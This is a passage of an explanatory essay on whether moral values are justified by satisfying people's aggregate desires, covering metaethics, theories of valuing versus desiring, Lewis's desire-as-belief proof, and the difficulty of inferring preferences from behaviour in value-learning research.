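# Whether moral values serve what people want, and whether a value system can be proved correct

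## What would it take to show that moral values are correct?

Moral values are the standards people use to judge conduct, including their own, whether or not they feel like following them. Many people believe that the right values are those that best satisfy everyone's desires taken together. On this view, a rule against stealing is right because people on the whole get more of what they want when others respect it. The view is attractive because it implies that investigators might settle moral questions by finding out enough facts, since what people want is itself a factual question.

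Whether moral values are correct is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. *What is Metaethics?*, an introductory essay, distinguishes the question "What is right?" from "What do people think is right?" Answering one can inform the answer to the other but does not settle it.

### Wanting a thing and judging it wrong

Suppose a woman misses the last bus and sees an unlocked bicycle outside the station. She wants to ride it home. She also believes that stealing is wrong, and she walks.

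Her wish to ride is a desire. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have a desire without acting on it. One example in the entry is Janet, who craves a yellow mango but is unwilling to go out and buy one. Similarly, the woman at the station still wants the bicycle as she walks past it.

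A preference is a desire for one option over another. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its form as "A prefers X to Y". A woman who prefers cycling home to walking may still prefer walking to riding a stolen bicycle, so what she prefers depends on how one describes the options.

Her belief that stealing is wrong has a different function, at least on the surface. She uses it to judge the ride, and she would judge the ride the same way on a night when she was more tempted. According to Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, one of the main features of values is that people use them as standards for evaluating actions, policies and one another. Another is that each person ranks their values by importance. A father who takes bread for a hungry child may accept the rule against stealing as fully as the woman does, but rank it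 below the care of his family. A value system is a set of moral values together with their order of priority, so two people can share all the same values and still hold different systems.

Schwartz would probably call "do not steal" a norm, because it concerns one kind of action and values in his sense apply to many. His ten basic values also include some that few people would call moral, such as hedonism and power. In everyday usage, which is looser, a rule by which people judge conduct is a moral value. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing something, or holding it to be worth wanting or doing, is a kind of desire.

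Other people have desires about the bicycle too. Its owner wants to find it in the morning, and other cyclists want to live in a town where they can forget a lock without having their bicycle stolen. Aggregate desires are the desires of everyone concerned, combined by some rule into one ranking or total. "What everyone wants, taken together" has no definite meaning until that rule is specified, because different rules can give different results. If six neighbours would mildly like to share the bicycle and the owner badly needs it to get to work, counting people favours the neighbours, while adding up the strength of each desire may favour the owner.

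### Three claims that people run together

Someone who thinks that the right values satisfy aggregate desires may have any of these claims in mind:

- The definitional claim: "correct", applied to a moral value, simply means that the value satisfies aggregate desires best.
- The factual claim: the moral values that people hold do in fact tend to satisfy aggregate desires.
- The justifying claim: what justifies a moral value is that it satisfies aggregate desires.

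The factual claim is the most ordinary of them. To test it on stealing, one would compare how far people get what they want with and without a rule against it, without first deciding whether theft is wrong. The rule probably serves nearly everyone in a village where every household has a field and a few tools. But if one family owns all the grain and the rest go hungry, the rule serves that family and keeps most of the others from getting what they want.

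Some researchers come close to building the factual claim into the meaning of "morality". The psychologist Joshua Greene, for instance, describes morality as a set of adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* includes a warning about such definitions: they often capture the function that the theorist thinks a morality ought to serve, and they have trouble with dysfunctional moralities that do not serve it. (A defender can reply that a failing heart is still a heart.)

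Values may fit people's desires only by accident. Values track desires if the values would change when what satisfies those desires changes. Suppose the hungry village's rule about grain dates from a time when there was plenty of land for all, and it suited what people wanted then. If the rule stays exactly as strict after one family has bought up the fields, it was not tracking their desires.

The justifying claim is about what makes a moral value correct. Suppose the woman at the station thinks taking the bicycle would be wrong because it belongs to somebody else. She can grant that the rule against stealing gives people more of what they want, but consider this a welcome side effect. If she is right, the factual claim is true of the rule and the justifying claim is false. In the village with the full barns, a villager who accepts the justifying claim can point out that the rule fails most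 people there and conclude that the village ought to change it. If the villager is right, the justifying claim is true even though the factual claim is false of that rule. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took a similar position, but were concerned with harm rather than frustrated desire. They gave most weight to avoiding and preventing harm, and criticised existing moralities that put purity or loyalty first. Such a standard would be of little use for reform if existing values already met it. Evidence that current values serve people badly therefore does not refute the justifying claim, and evidence that they serve people well does little by itself to support it.

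The definitional claim is the boldest. If it is true, anyone who grants that a rule best satisfies aggregate desires but wonders whether it is correct has misunderstood the word "correct". G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that every definition of this kind fails, because people can doubt it without misunderstanding the words. Someone who wonders whether a triangle has three sides does not know what a triangle is, but someone who wonders whether something that satisfies our desires is really good seems to understand the question. The woman at the station could raise that doubt about the rule against stealing, and her friends would know what she meant.

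The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sets out a reply using the example of water. A competent speaker can wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. Correctness might likewise turn out to be the satisfaction of aggregate desires, even though the two phrases differ in meaning. This preserves something close to the definitional claim, but nobody learned the composition of water by reflecting on the word, and a defender would need some other way to discover what correctness is. The justifying claim can survive the failure of the definition. A person may argue, as a matter of moral conviction, that satisfying desires is what makes a rule right, while admitting that her opponents speak the language as well as she does.

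### What an argument can establish

Descriptive claims are about how things are, and normative claims are about how they ought to be. "Morality" can be used descriptively, for a code that some group or person in fact endorses, or normatively, for a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the definition of morality compares this to the difference between what people actually treat as food, which includes some indigestible things, and what they would count as food if they reasoned well and knew all the facts. Cognitive scientists typically study morality in the descriptive sense (Barrett 2026, *Morality*), so psychologists' findings about morality are usually about what people judge to be wrong.

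The factual claim is descriptive and the justifying claim is normative. An argument from the desires of a population to the correctness of its rules has to use both kinds of material:

1. A moral rule is correct if it satisfies aggregate desires better than any alternative.
2. The rule against stealing satisfies aggregate desires better than any alternative.
3. Therefore the rule against stealing is correct.

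This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion follows from its premises, but it is sound only if the premises are also true. If line 1 instead used the condition "if the tallest person in the village likes it", and line 2 said "the tallest person in the village likes the rule against stealing", the argument would still be valid, but it should persuade nobody. Without line 1, the conclusion does not follow, which is an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Line 1 is a bridge premise, one that links a descriptive claim to a normative one. Even the most careful survey of theft and its effects would provide evidence about line 2 but not about line 1.

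### Meeting the wrong specification

Engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which is checking that something meets a stated specification, and validation, which is checking that the specification is the right one. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", both reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA's *Product Verification*, part of the agency's guidance for its engineers, includes nearly the same questions.

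A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list provably meets this specification for every possible input, because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. *Week 7*, a set of course notes on formal specification, uses this case to show that the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. That second condition would not be enough alone either, because a program that reverses the list would meet it but turn 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3, which is still out of order.

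The proof about the empty list is valid, but somebody made a mistake earlier, when turning what they wanted into a formula. Princeton University's *Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving programs correct, explains that one can prove that a program satisfies a specification, but not that the specification is right, because it starts as an informal requirement in someone's mind. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A partial remedy, according to the chapter, is to write the specification in two different ways and prove that they are equivalent. For sorting, one version compares each number with its neighbour, and the other compares every pair of numbers in the list. This catches slips of wording, but it would not have caught the empty list, which passes both versions because they check only the order of the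 numbers.

The argument about stealing has the same structure. Checking whether the rule against stealing best satisfies aggregate desires is verification. Asking whether that is the right standard for a moral rule is validation, and showing that the rule meets the standard is no evidence that the standard is right.

The parallel with engineering fails at validation. Engineers validate a product by checking that it does what the customer intended, because the customer's wishes set its purpose, but nobody has that role for morality. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) ran into this difficulty in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* when they applied verification and validation to the ethical behaviour of machines. They describe validation as confirming that the requirements are what the end-users want, but they find it unclear where ethical requirements should come from, and mention regulators,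 designers and users as possible sources. Consulting the users may be a sensible policy for a robot, but as a test of whether moral values ought to satisfy desires it would be circular, because it assumes that what people want is the standard to check against.

### What "correct" can mean

We can validate a moral standard only if there is something for it to get right. Moral realists think there is. They hold that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them are true. A fuller version of the view adds that the truth of these claims does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, "any more than we can make bombs safe by agreeing that they are." For a realist, a value system is correct in roughly the way a map is, and a whole society could agree on an incorrect one.

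Anti-realists deny this in three main ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates with the example of stealing. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments do not make claims that could be true or false. A. J. Ayer held that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false, and that saying it is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, calling a value correct more or less amounts to voicing support for it. Error theorists think that the sentence does make a claim, but that the claim is untrue because nothing has the property of being morally wrong. Their attitude to morality resembles an atheist's attitude to religious claims, and on their view no argument could show that stealing is wrong.

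Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but hold that these facts depend on us. The entry compares them to the value of a diamond. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, but it is worth $1,000 only because people regard it as worth that much. People can still know the price or be mistaken about it. Similarly, a non-objectivist can call a moral value correct, meaning that it agrees with whatever attitudes or practices determine the moral facts.

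Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* that 62% of the nearly 2,000 professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the question only as "moral realism or moral anti-realism?", and philosophers disagree about how much "realism" covers. Some of the 62% may mean only that certain moral claims are true, not that they are true independently of what people think. If Dancy is right about bombs, a majority could not settle the matter anyway.

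Both realists and non-objectivists can hold the aggregate-desire view. Desires exist only in minds, but that doesn't make the view non-objectivist, because on almost any theory the wrongness of an act depends partly on something mental, such as the pain it causes or the intention behind it. A realist can hold that stealing is wrong because it frustrates people's desires, and that frustrating them would be wrong even if everyone thought otherwise. A non-objectivist can hold that satisfying desires is the standard only because people are committed to treating it as one. Both would want the same evidence about what people desire and how well the rule against stealing serves those desires, but they would disagree about what could support the bridge premise. The realist needs a reason to think it true independently of anyone's opinion, and the non-objectivist has to show that people's own commitments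 lead to it. An error theorist would reject the premise regardless of the evidence about desires.

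## How does valuing something differ from wanting it?

Anyone who wants to judge moral values by aggregate desires has to decide which attitudes count as desires. The woman at the station wants the bicycle, but she also values honesty more than a quick ride home. If valuing honesty is a kind of desire, both attitudes count. If it is something else, such as a belief, then it doesn't count, just as her belief that the last bus has gone doesn't.

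A person can want something without valuing it. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing worthwhile in this. He might even act on his desire, but he does not value his opponent's injury. Philosophers disagree about what his desire lacks.

### Desires about desires

Perhaps merely wanting something differs from valuing it because no other desire backs the want. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires to do something from second-order desires to have or lack some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that makes them act. He called this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan thinks that many people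 misread Frankfurt, partly because he uses "the will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act.

*Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates the idea with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to want it, but the craving is too strong. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but no attitude towards it. He may also want to avoid the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on.

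Frankfurt's paper uses the example of a physician to show why wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. The physician treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. So he wants to feel a genuine desire for the drug, one that pulls him towards taking it. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and would be alarmed if the craving led him to. He has a second-order desire, because he wants to crave the drug, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to determine what he does.

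Frankfurt was trying to explain what a person is and what free will is, but his distinction also suggests defining valuing something as wanting one's desire for it to be effective. This definition gives sensible answers in the cases so far. The unwilling addict values staying off the drug, the physician does not value taking it, and the squash player presumably hopes he won't act on his urge.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989, reprinted 1999), David Lewis held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, he argued, is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire his high and hate himself for desiring it. If he does not desire an ordinary sober life but wishes he did, then on Lewis's account he values sobriety.

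The physician is a problem for Lewis's definition because he desires to desire the drug but does not value it at all. Frankfurt's volitions can account for the physician, but similar cases are a problem for them too. Suppose a rich aunt will leave her nephew a fortune if he goes to the opera with her out of a love of opera, and he cannot fool her. He wants to desire opera and wants that desire to be what takes him there, but he values the money, not the opera.

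A defender could count only the second-order desires that a person has for their own sake. This excludes the physician and the nephew, but it also excludes people who do value something. A man whose friend is ill may wish he were keener to visit because visits would do the friend good. His second-order desire wouldn't count because it serves a further purpose, the friend's good, even though that is what he values.

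Watson objected more generally that the unwilling addict's desire for his craving to lose is only one more desire in the conflict, with no special authority to show what he values. The addict might have conflicting second-order desires and not care which prevails, which would make him a wanton one level up. If a third-order desire is needed to settle the matter, its authority can be questioned in the same way, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question about higher levels remains. Watson found this arbitrary because it gives no reason for the regress to stop there. If decisive commitment is what matters, a person could also commit himself directly to a first-order desire, and higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

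In his contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the symposium in which Lewis's definition appeared, Michael Smith identified a related weakness. He used Philippa Foot's example of the citizens of Leningrad, who loved their city. It would be absurd for a Leningrader to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, because each simply loves the place where he grew up. But someone who cares about justice does disapprove of a person who cares only about himself, and thinks that person is making some kind of mistake.

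A desire theorist might try to explain the difference with second-order attitudes. Smith dislikes it when people grin constantly, but he would happily lose this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive, whereas a lover of justice would hate to stop caring about justice. Smith thought this did not address the main worry, because a thoroughly selfish person could hate the prospect of caring about justice just as much, and the two sets of attitudes would exactly mirror each other. He thought people are unwilling to give up caring about justice because they believe that caring about it is justified.

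### Judging what is worth doing

Watson's own account separates a person's evaluations from his motives altogether. The motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. The valuational system consists of whatever, together with his beliefs about the facts, leads him to judge what he should do, all things considered. The two usually overlap, or nobody would act on their values. They conflict in the squash player, who acts unfreely if he hits his opponent with the racquet. His own motivational system then prevents him from doing what he values most, according to *Free Agency*.

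This avoids the regress because the person's question is about actions. The woman at the station asks whether taking the bicycle is worth doing, so she need not decide which of her desires she would like to be strongest. She could conclude that she ought to walk home even if she had no desire to walk.

Judging that something is worth doing seems to be believing that it is good. If so, this belief must have some connection with desire. Smith points out that people deliberate in order to act, so a person who concluded "Yes, this is desirable, but so what?" would have missed the point of deliberating. He therefore thinks that anyone who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is to that extent irrational. The motivation may be weak, and other desires may outweigh it.

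### Can desire match belief?

David Hume denied that any belief rationally requires a desire, and David Lewis agreed. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel, Lewis tried to prove that a rational person's desires cannot match her beliefs about what is good.

The proof uses decision theory, which represents how firmly a person believes a claim by a probability, P, between 0 and 1. It represents how much she wants the claim to be true by another number, its desirability, V. Lewis's simplest version puts desirability on a scale from 0 to 1 as well, and treats a thing as either good or not good. Let A be any claim. The view he attacked is then:

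V(A) = P(A is good)

In words, a rational person wants A exactly as much as she believes that A is good. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rational person's desire for A always equals her probability that A is good, both before and after she learns anything.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
3. So learning that A is true must not change her probability that A is good. In other words, "A" and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent.
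4. But she can learn something else that destroys this independence.

Suppose the woman who missed the last bus hears that the town may start a night bus. Let A be the claim that it will. She gives A a probability of 1/2. She also gives 1/2 to the claim that a night bus would be good, since it might be noisy or take money from the daytime service. She thinks neither claim is evidence for or against the other, so she considers the four combinations equally likely.

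A councillor she trusts then tells her that either the town will start the bus, or the bus would be good, or both. This rules out the case where neither is true and leaves the other three equally likely.

| Possibility | Probability at first | After learning "A or A is good" |
|---|---|---|
| The bus comes and is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The bus comes and is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The bus does not come but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
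| The bus does not come and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The bus is good in two of the three remaining cases, so her probability that it is good has risen to 2/3. By step 1, her desire for the bus is now 2/3 as well. But the bus is good in only one of the two cases in which it comes, so her probability that it is good, given that it comes, is still 1/2. If she next learns that the bus is coming, her probability that it is good falls to 1/2 and her desire has to fall with it, which step 2 forbids. She has done nothing unreasonable, since she only adjusted her probabilities by the standard rule, which sets a claim's new probability to its old probability given what she has learned.

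The proof also works against weaker versions of the thesis, in which desire is only roughly equal to the belief, or proportional to it. As Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*, the degrees of desire and belief can move far apart in either direction.

Christian Piller argues in *Doing What Is Best* that Lewis's proof, if it succeeds, would refute any plausible theory of rationality. A rational egoist wants whatever he believes is best for himself, and a follower of decision theory wants whatever she believes has the highest expected utility. In both cases a belief requires a desire, and the proof does not depend on what "good" means. Piller concludes that Lewis must have made a mistake. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) make a similar point about someone who reads "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires". Lewis's result therefore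 gives no special support to the view that good is whatever satisfies desires.

### Two ways out of the proof

The proof assumes that "A is good" keeps the same meaning throughout, an assumption Hájek and Pettit drop. Lewis required a single claim about the goodness of A that would fit every rational person in every state of mind. Hájek and Pettit require only that each state of mind has some such claim, which may change when the state of mind does. Suppose that by "a night bus would be good" the woman means "I approve of a night bus". The councillor's news may change her attitudes, and different possibilities would then make her sentence true. The figures of 2/3 and 1/2 would apply only to her old claim, and her desire could still match the new one.

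Lewis anticipated this move and complained, "It's too easy, and no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory. But if John calls the bus good and Mary denies it, John has reported his approval and Mary her disapproval. Both reports can be true, so John and Mary no longer seem to disagree. Hájek and Pettit reply that people often assume that their minds work alike. A difference in approval then suggests that one of them has missed some information or formed an attitude badly, which gives them something to argue about. This seems right for two residents with different information about bus noise, but it is less convincing when the parties know the same facts and still disagree.

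What is right more plausibly depends on a person's state of mind than what is good does. On some theories, the right action for a person is the one that promises the most good given the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes, so what is right for her depends partly on her state of mind even if what is good does not. Hájek and Pettit use this to argue that people who believe in objective goodness can also avoid the proof's conclusion.

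Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2 instead. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. News that a person already expects is worth little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surviving the day is 20 units better for someone than dying, and that news that tells her nothing is worth 0. If her chance of surviving is 50%, news of survival is worth +10 and news of death −10. If her chance is 99%, the figures are +0.2 and −19.8. In both cases the probability-weighted average must be 0. So in the theory Lewis used, a claim's desirability normally changes as the claim becomes more probable, which contradicts his own assumption.

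Lewis defended the assumption by arguing that a fully detailed possibility includes every fact about what is good in it, so our opinions about goodness cannot affect how good we take it to be. For example, he thought that if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer for ever, that would be good, even though we are sure that pain is not good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requires claims about their own goodness, such as a complete description of the world that includes the statement that the description itself would be good. A person can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view on whether it would be good for rain to be good. They point to an earlier framework by Bradley and List that avoids this problem by keeping ordinary facts separate from facts about their goodness.

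Their diagnosis points to a difference between valuing and desire, at least as Jeffrey measures it. Socrates says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire what they do not have. But a woman certain of her good health can value it as much as one waiting for test results. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers measuring desire change, while her ranking of the possible worlds, with health above illness, can stay the same.

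Bradley and Stefánsson rescue the simple thesis from Lewis's argument, then refute it themselves. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and are equally likely to drown. We are almost certain that it would be good for Ann to survive, so the thesis puts the desirability of her survival close to 1. But we want both to survive about twice as much as we want Ann alone to survive; that is, we would be indifferent between Ann surviving for certain and an even chance of both surviving or neither. The thesis would then require the probability that it is good for both to survive to be nearly 2, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. With six friends in the water, the thesis would allow a probability of at most 1/6 that saving a particular one would be good.

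The mistake is to treat a degree of belief in goodness as if it were a degree of goodness. Piller compares being convinced that his phone works half the time with thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. John Broome's alternative, Desire-as-Expectation, keeps the two apart. It divides possible worlds into levels of goodness and sets the desire for A equal to the goodness one expects if A is true:

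V(A) = the sum, over all levels i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

Suppose the woman thinks that, if there is a night bus, there is a 3/4 chance of a world good to degree 8 and a 1/4 chance of one good to degree 4. Her desire for the bus should then be (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 4) = 7. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this formula follows from Jeffrey's theory once the levels of goodness are in place.

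Learning A does not change any probability that is already conditional on A, so the formula still seems to imply that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged, which is the assumption they rejected. They solve this by letting some worlds move from one level to another when a person's desirabilities change, so that "good to degree 7" no longer picks out the same worlds. This brings their view close to Hájek and Pettit's, although they think that the objective ranking of worlds, if there is one, need not change.

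Lewis's proof therefore does not show that a rational person's desires must diverge from her beliefs about what is good. But it does not follow that valuing something is the same as believing it is good. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that the thesis they defend concerns what rationality requires and does not make desires and beliefs the same state. They also note that both sides can accept the thesis, because "good to degree i" can mean "satisfies my desires to degree i".

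### Values as what appeals when imagined

In November 2025, the researcher John Wentworth started an argument about this on the internet forum LessWrong with his post *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. He proposed that people can find their values by imagining things and noticing which of them feel "yummy", meaning that they produce yearning and a sense that one would be more complete with them. His examples included a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. When a commenter asked whether the values were the feelings or the things that trigger them, he answered that they were, roughly, the things.

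He contrasted values in this sense with goodness, by which he meant the messages people spread about what others should value. He did not recommend ignoring those messages. In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he argued that people can keep the useful parts of morality without accepting all of it.

Several commenters objected that Wentworth had defined something other than values. Steven Byrnes thought that what Wentworth called values was closer to what most people call desires. Another commenter said that "What do you value?" and "What are your values?" are different questions. Helping sick friends is one of his considered values, but when he imagines buying groceries for one and leaving them on the doorstep, he feels no yearning, and the errand mostly seems annoying.

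Wentworth's definition can partly accommodate this. The errand is a means to the friend's recovery, which may appeal to the person driving even though the drive does not. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth advised readers to consider how well their values will be satisfied in the long run, and not only what feels good at the moment. But this reply works only if the recovery appeals to the person driving when he imagines it. People also help relatives they find tiresome, and they wouldn't think they must secretly yearn to do something in order to value doing it.

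Byrnes's main complaint was that Wentworth had left out norms that people adopt as their own. He described a 12-year-old girl who has learned from older teenagers and celebrities that crop tops with giant sweatpants are cool. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. She also has a private way of arranging her pillows that nobody taught her. The norms about clothes and kindness both came from other people, but she embraces the one about clothes wholeheartedly and would be insulted to hear that she was copying anyone.

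Wentworth accepted the case and replied that the style is one of the girl's true values if it triggers the yearning on its own, wherever she got it from. If she really yearns to be liked, then being liked is the value. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens his original contrast, because the messages that make up goodness can become part of what a person values. It is also hard to apply, since the girl may have no way of telling whether she yearns for the sweatpants or for the approval of the people who wear them.

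A commenter raised a harder case, an addict for whom nothing is as appealing to imagine as more heroin, in a society that condemns it. The commenter compared him with Wentworth's central example of someone whose values conflict with what others call good, a gay man in a society that condemns gay relationships. Wentworth's definition treats the two men alike, because each finds something intensely appealing that people around him condemn, and each may be ashamed. The commenter thought that any adequate account has to distinguish them, and suggested that they differ in what they want to want. On this view, the addict correctly believes that he does not want to want heroin, while the ashamed gay man mistakenly believes that he does not want to want men.

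That is close to Lewis's definition, but it adds that people can be mistaken about their second-order desires. The addition is essential because both men would say they wanted to be rid of their desire. But the commenter then needs evidence, apart from what the men say, that one is mistaken and the other is not.

Wentworth's remarks to another commenter suggest that he would accept the conclusion about heroin. He said that drugs can overwrite a person's values, and that people usually have reason to avoid this beforehand but no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it afterwards. This is consistent, but it implies that an unwilling addict who begs for treatment is asking for something contrary to his values. Another commenter described a similar case without drugs. Alex learned in a frightening childhood that doing a certain thing would keep him safe, and he still feels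 a strong pull towards it. He now knows the pull rests on a false picture of his life and would delete it if he could.

Feelings of appeal also fade with habit. One commenter noted that a new relationship feels more exciting than the same relationship ten years later, even if it has become far more valuable to the person in it. Nor do feelings of appeal settle priorities. Another commenter proposed that values are whatever guides a person through trade-offs. A man may feel warmly about saving his son and about saving ten strangers, but what he values becomes clear only when he has to choose between them. This fits the idea that people rank their values, although a choice made in panic may reveal the strongest desire instead.

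### Keeping a value after losing the desire

The philosopher Michael Stocker, whom Smith quotes, pointed out that illness, exhaustion or despair can take away a person's motivation without changing his judgement. Such a person "sees all the good to be won or saved" but has no desire to pursue it. If this happened to the man whose friend is ill, he would still think the visits mattered and be glad when somebody else went, but he would no longer want to go himself.

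On Wentworth's definition, the man no longer values visiting his friend if he feels no enthusiasm when he imagines it, and he may not value recovering either. The definition wrongly counts an illness as a change of values, as it did with the addict. Lewis's definition avoids this error as long as the man wishes he wanted to go. Frankfurt's volitions do too, if they can include wanting an absent desire to return and take effect. But a deep enough depression can remove those wishes as well, and then both definitions imply that he has stopped valuing the visits.

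If valuing something is believing it is good, the man values the visits as much as ever, which seems right. But his neighbour also believes that visiting the sick is good, and has never felt any inclination to do it. It is odd to say that the two men value it equally. Smith distinguishes between recognising a norm and embracing it. A person can know that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and not care. The neighbour seems to treat visiting the sick the same way.

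Smith could call both men irrational, since each judges something desirable without being motivated to do it, but that does not distinguish them. The difference seems to be that the depressed man used to want to visit and would want to again if he recovered. A definition of valuing that mentions this relies on desire again. Watson's account has the same problem. It correctly separates what a person values from what moves him, but if the valuational system consists only of beliefs about what is good, the account cannot distinguish the neighbour from the friend. If the system also contains desires, Watson has to explain what gives those desires their authority, which is the question he put to Frankfurt.

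## Can we find out what people want apart from the values they were taught?

Anyone who claims that moral values serve people's desires needs a way to identify those desires without looking at the values. Suppose an investigator asks whether the rule about grain gives the hungry villagers what they want, and counts their wish to respect property as one of their desires. The rule then satisfies a desire that exists only because parents taught the rule. By this method, a rule against whistling would also count as serving people's desires if parents taught it as thoroughly.

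### Reading desires off conduct

Economists often infer what people want from their choices, which an observer can record without asking about anyone's morals. But a choice reveals a desire only if the person chooses competently. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and get two. Taken literally, their choices show that they prefer fewer treats, but most people would conclude that they want more and cannot help pointing at the larger number.

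Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that conduct alone cannot settle such questions. They divide any explanation of a person's conduct into two parts. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much she wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a choice for every situation, and it includes all her reasoning, mistakes and biases. An explanation fits if

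planner(reward function) = conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner produces that conduct when given that reward function. They prove it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that conduct. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help.

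Three explanations therefore fit everything the woman at the station does, including her walk past the bicycle:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever she in fact does scores 1, and every other action scores 0 | She picks the action with the highest score |
| Whatever she in fact does scores −1, and every other action scores 0 | She picks the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing: every action scores 0 | She follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |

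It doesn't help to ask her, because answering questions is also conduct, and all three explanations predict the same answers.

If an observer knows how a person turns desires into choices, seeing her choose in more varied circumstances can help the observer work out what she wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports a proof of this for an agent who chooses in a known and roughly rational way. Two environments are enough to recover the agent's reward function (a measure of what it wants) up to a constant, as long as the consequences of actions differ enough between them. If the observer doesn't know how the agent turns desires into choices, no number of environments is enough.

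### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. A program that produces a fitting explanation can also produce the person's conduct, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting explanation can be much simpler than a bare description of her conduct.
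2. Short extra instructions also turn the bare description into each of the explanations in the table. One such instruction is "give a score of 1 to whatever she does".
3. So all three are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be.

Suppose the sensible explanation is that the woman wants to get home honestly and is fairly good at getting what she wants. The reversed explanation is that she wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it. The two explanations are about equally simple, because one short instruction that reverses the sign of both parts turns either into the other.

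Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than those in the table, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of this error for each product. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by examples. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Even without the conjecture, the mirror image is a serious problem, because a method that cannot distinguish a desire from its opposite cannot test whether values serve desires.

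People nevertheless judge each other's desires all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, such as what counts as a sensible way to pursue a goal. They treat their result as a case of Hume's point about "is" and "ought". The comparison seems loose, because what the woman wants is a fact about her. An observer makes a normative judgment when deciding which of her choices are mistakes. A hungry villager who leaves the grain alone may care more about honesty than about bread, or his upbringing may be stopping him from getting what he wants. He does the same thing in both cases, but the rule serves him only in the first.

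Evidence from the brain might rule out some explanations, such as the fixed list. However, Sotala cites research suggesting that craving something and liking it depend on distinct brain processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. A neuroscientist who could measure both would still have to decide which one counts as the desire.

### What extra assumptions can recover

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested some ways around the theorem on simulated agents. The agents moved around a grid where some squares carried rewards and others penalties. Many had human-like faults, such as overconfidence or a weakness for nearby temptations. A program inferred what each agent wanted, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward one could get by acting on that inference.

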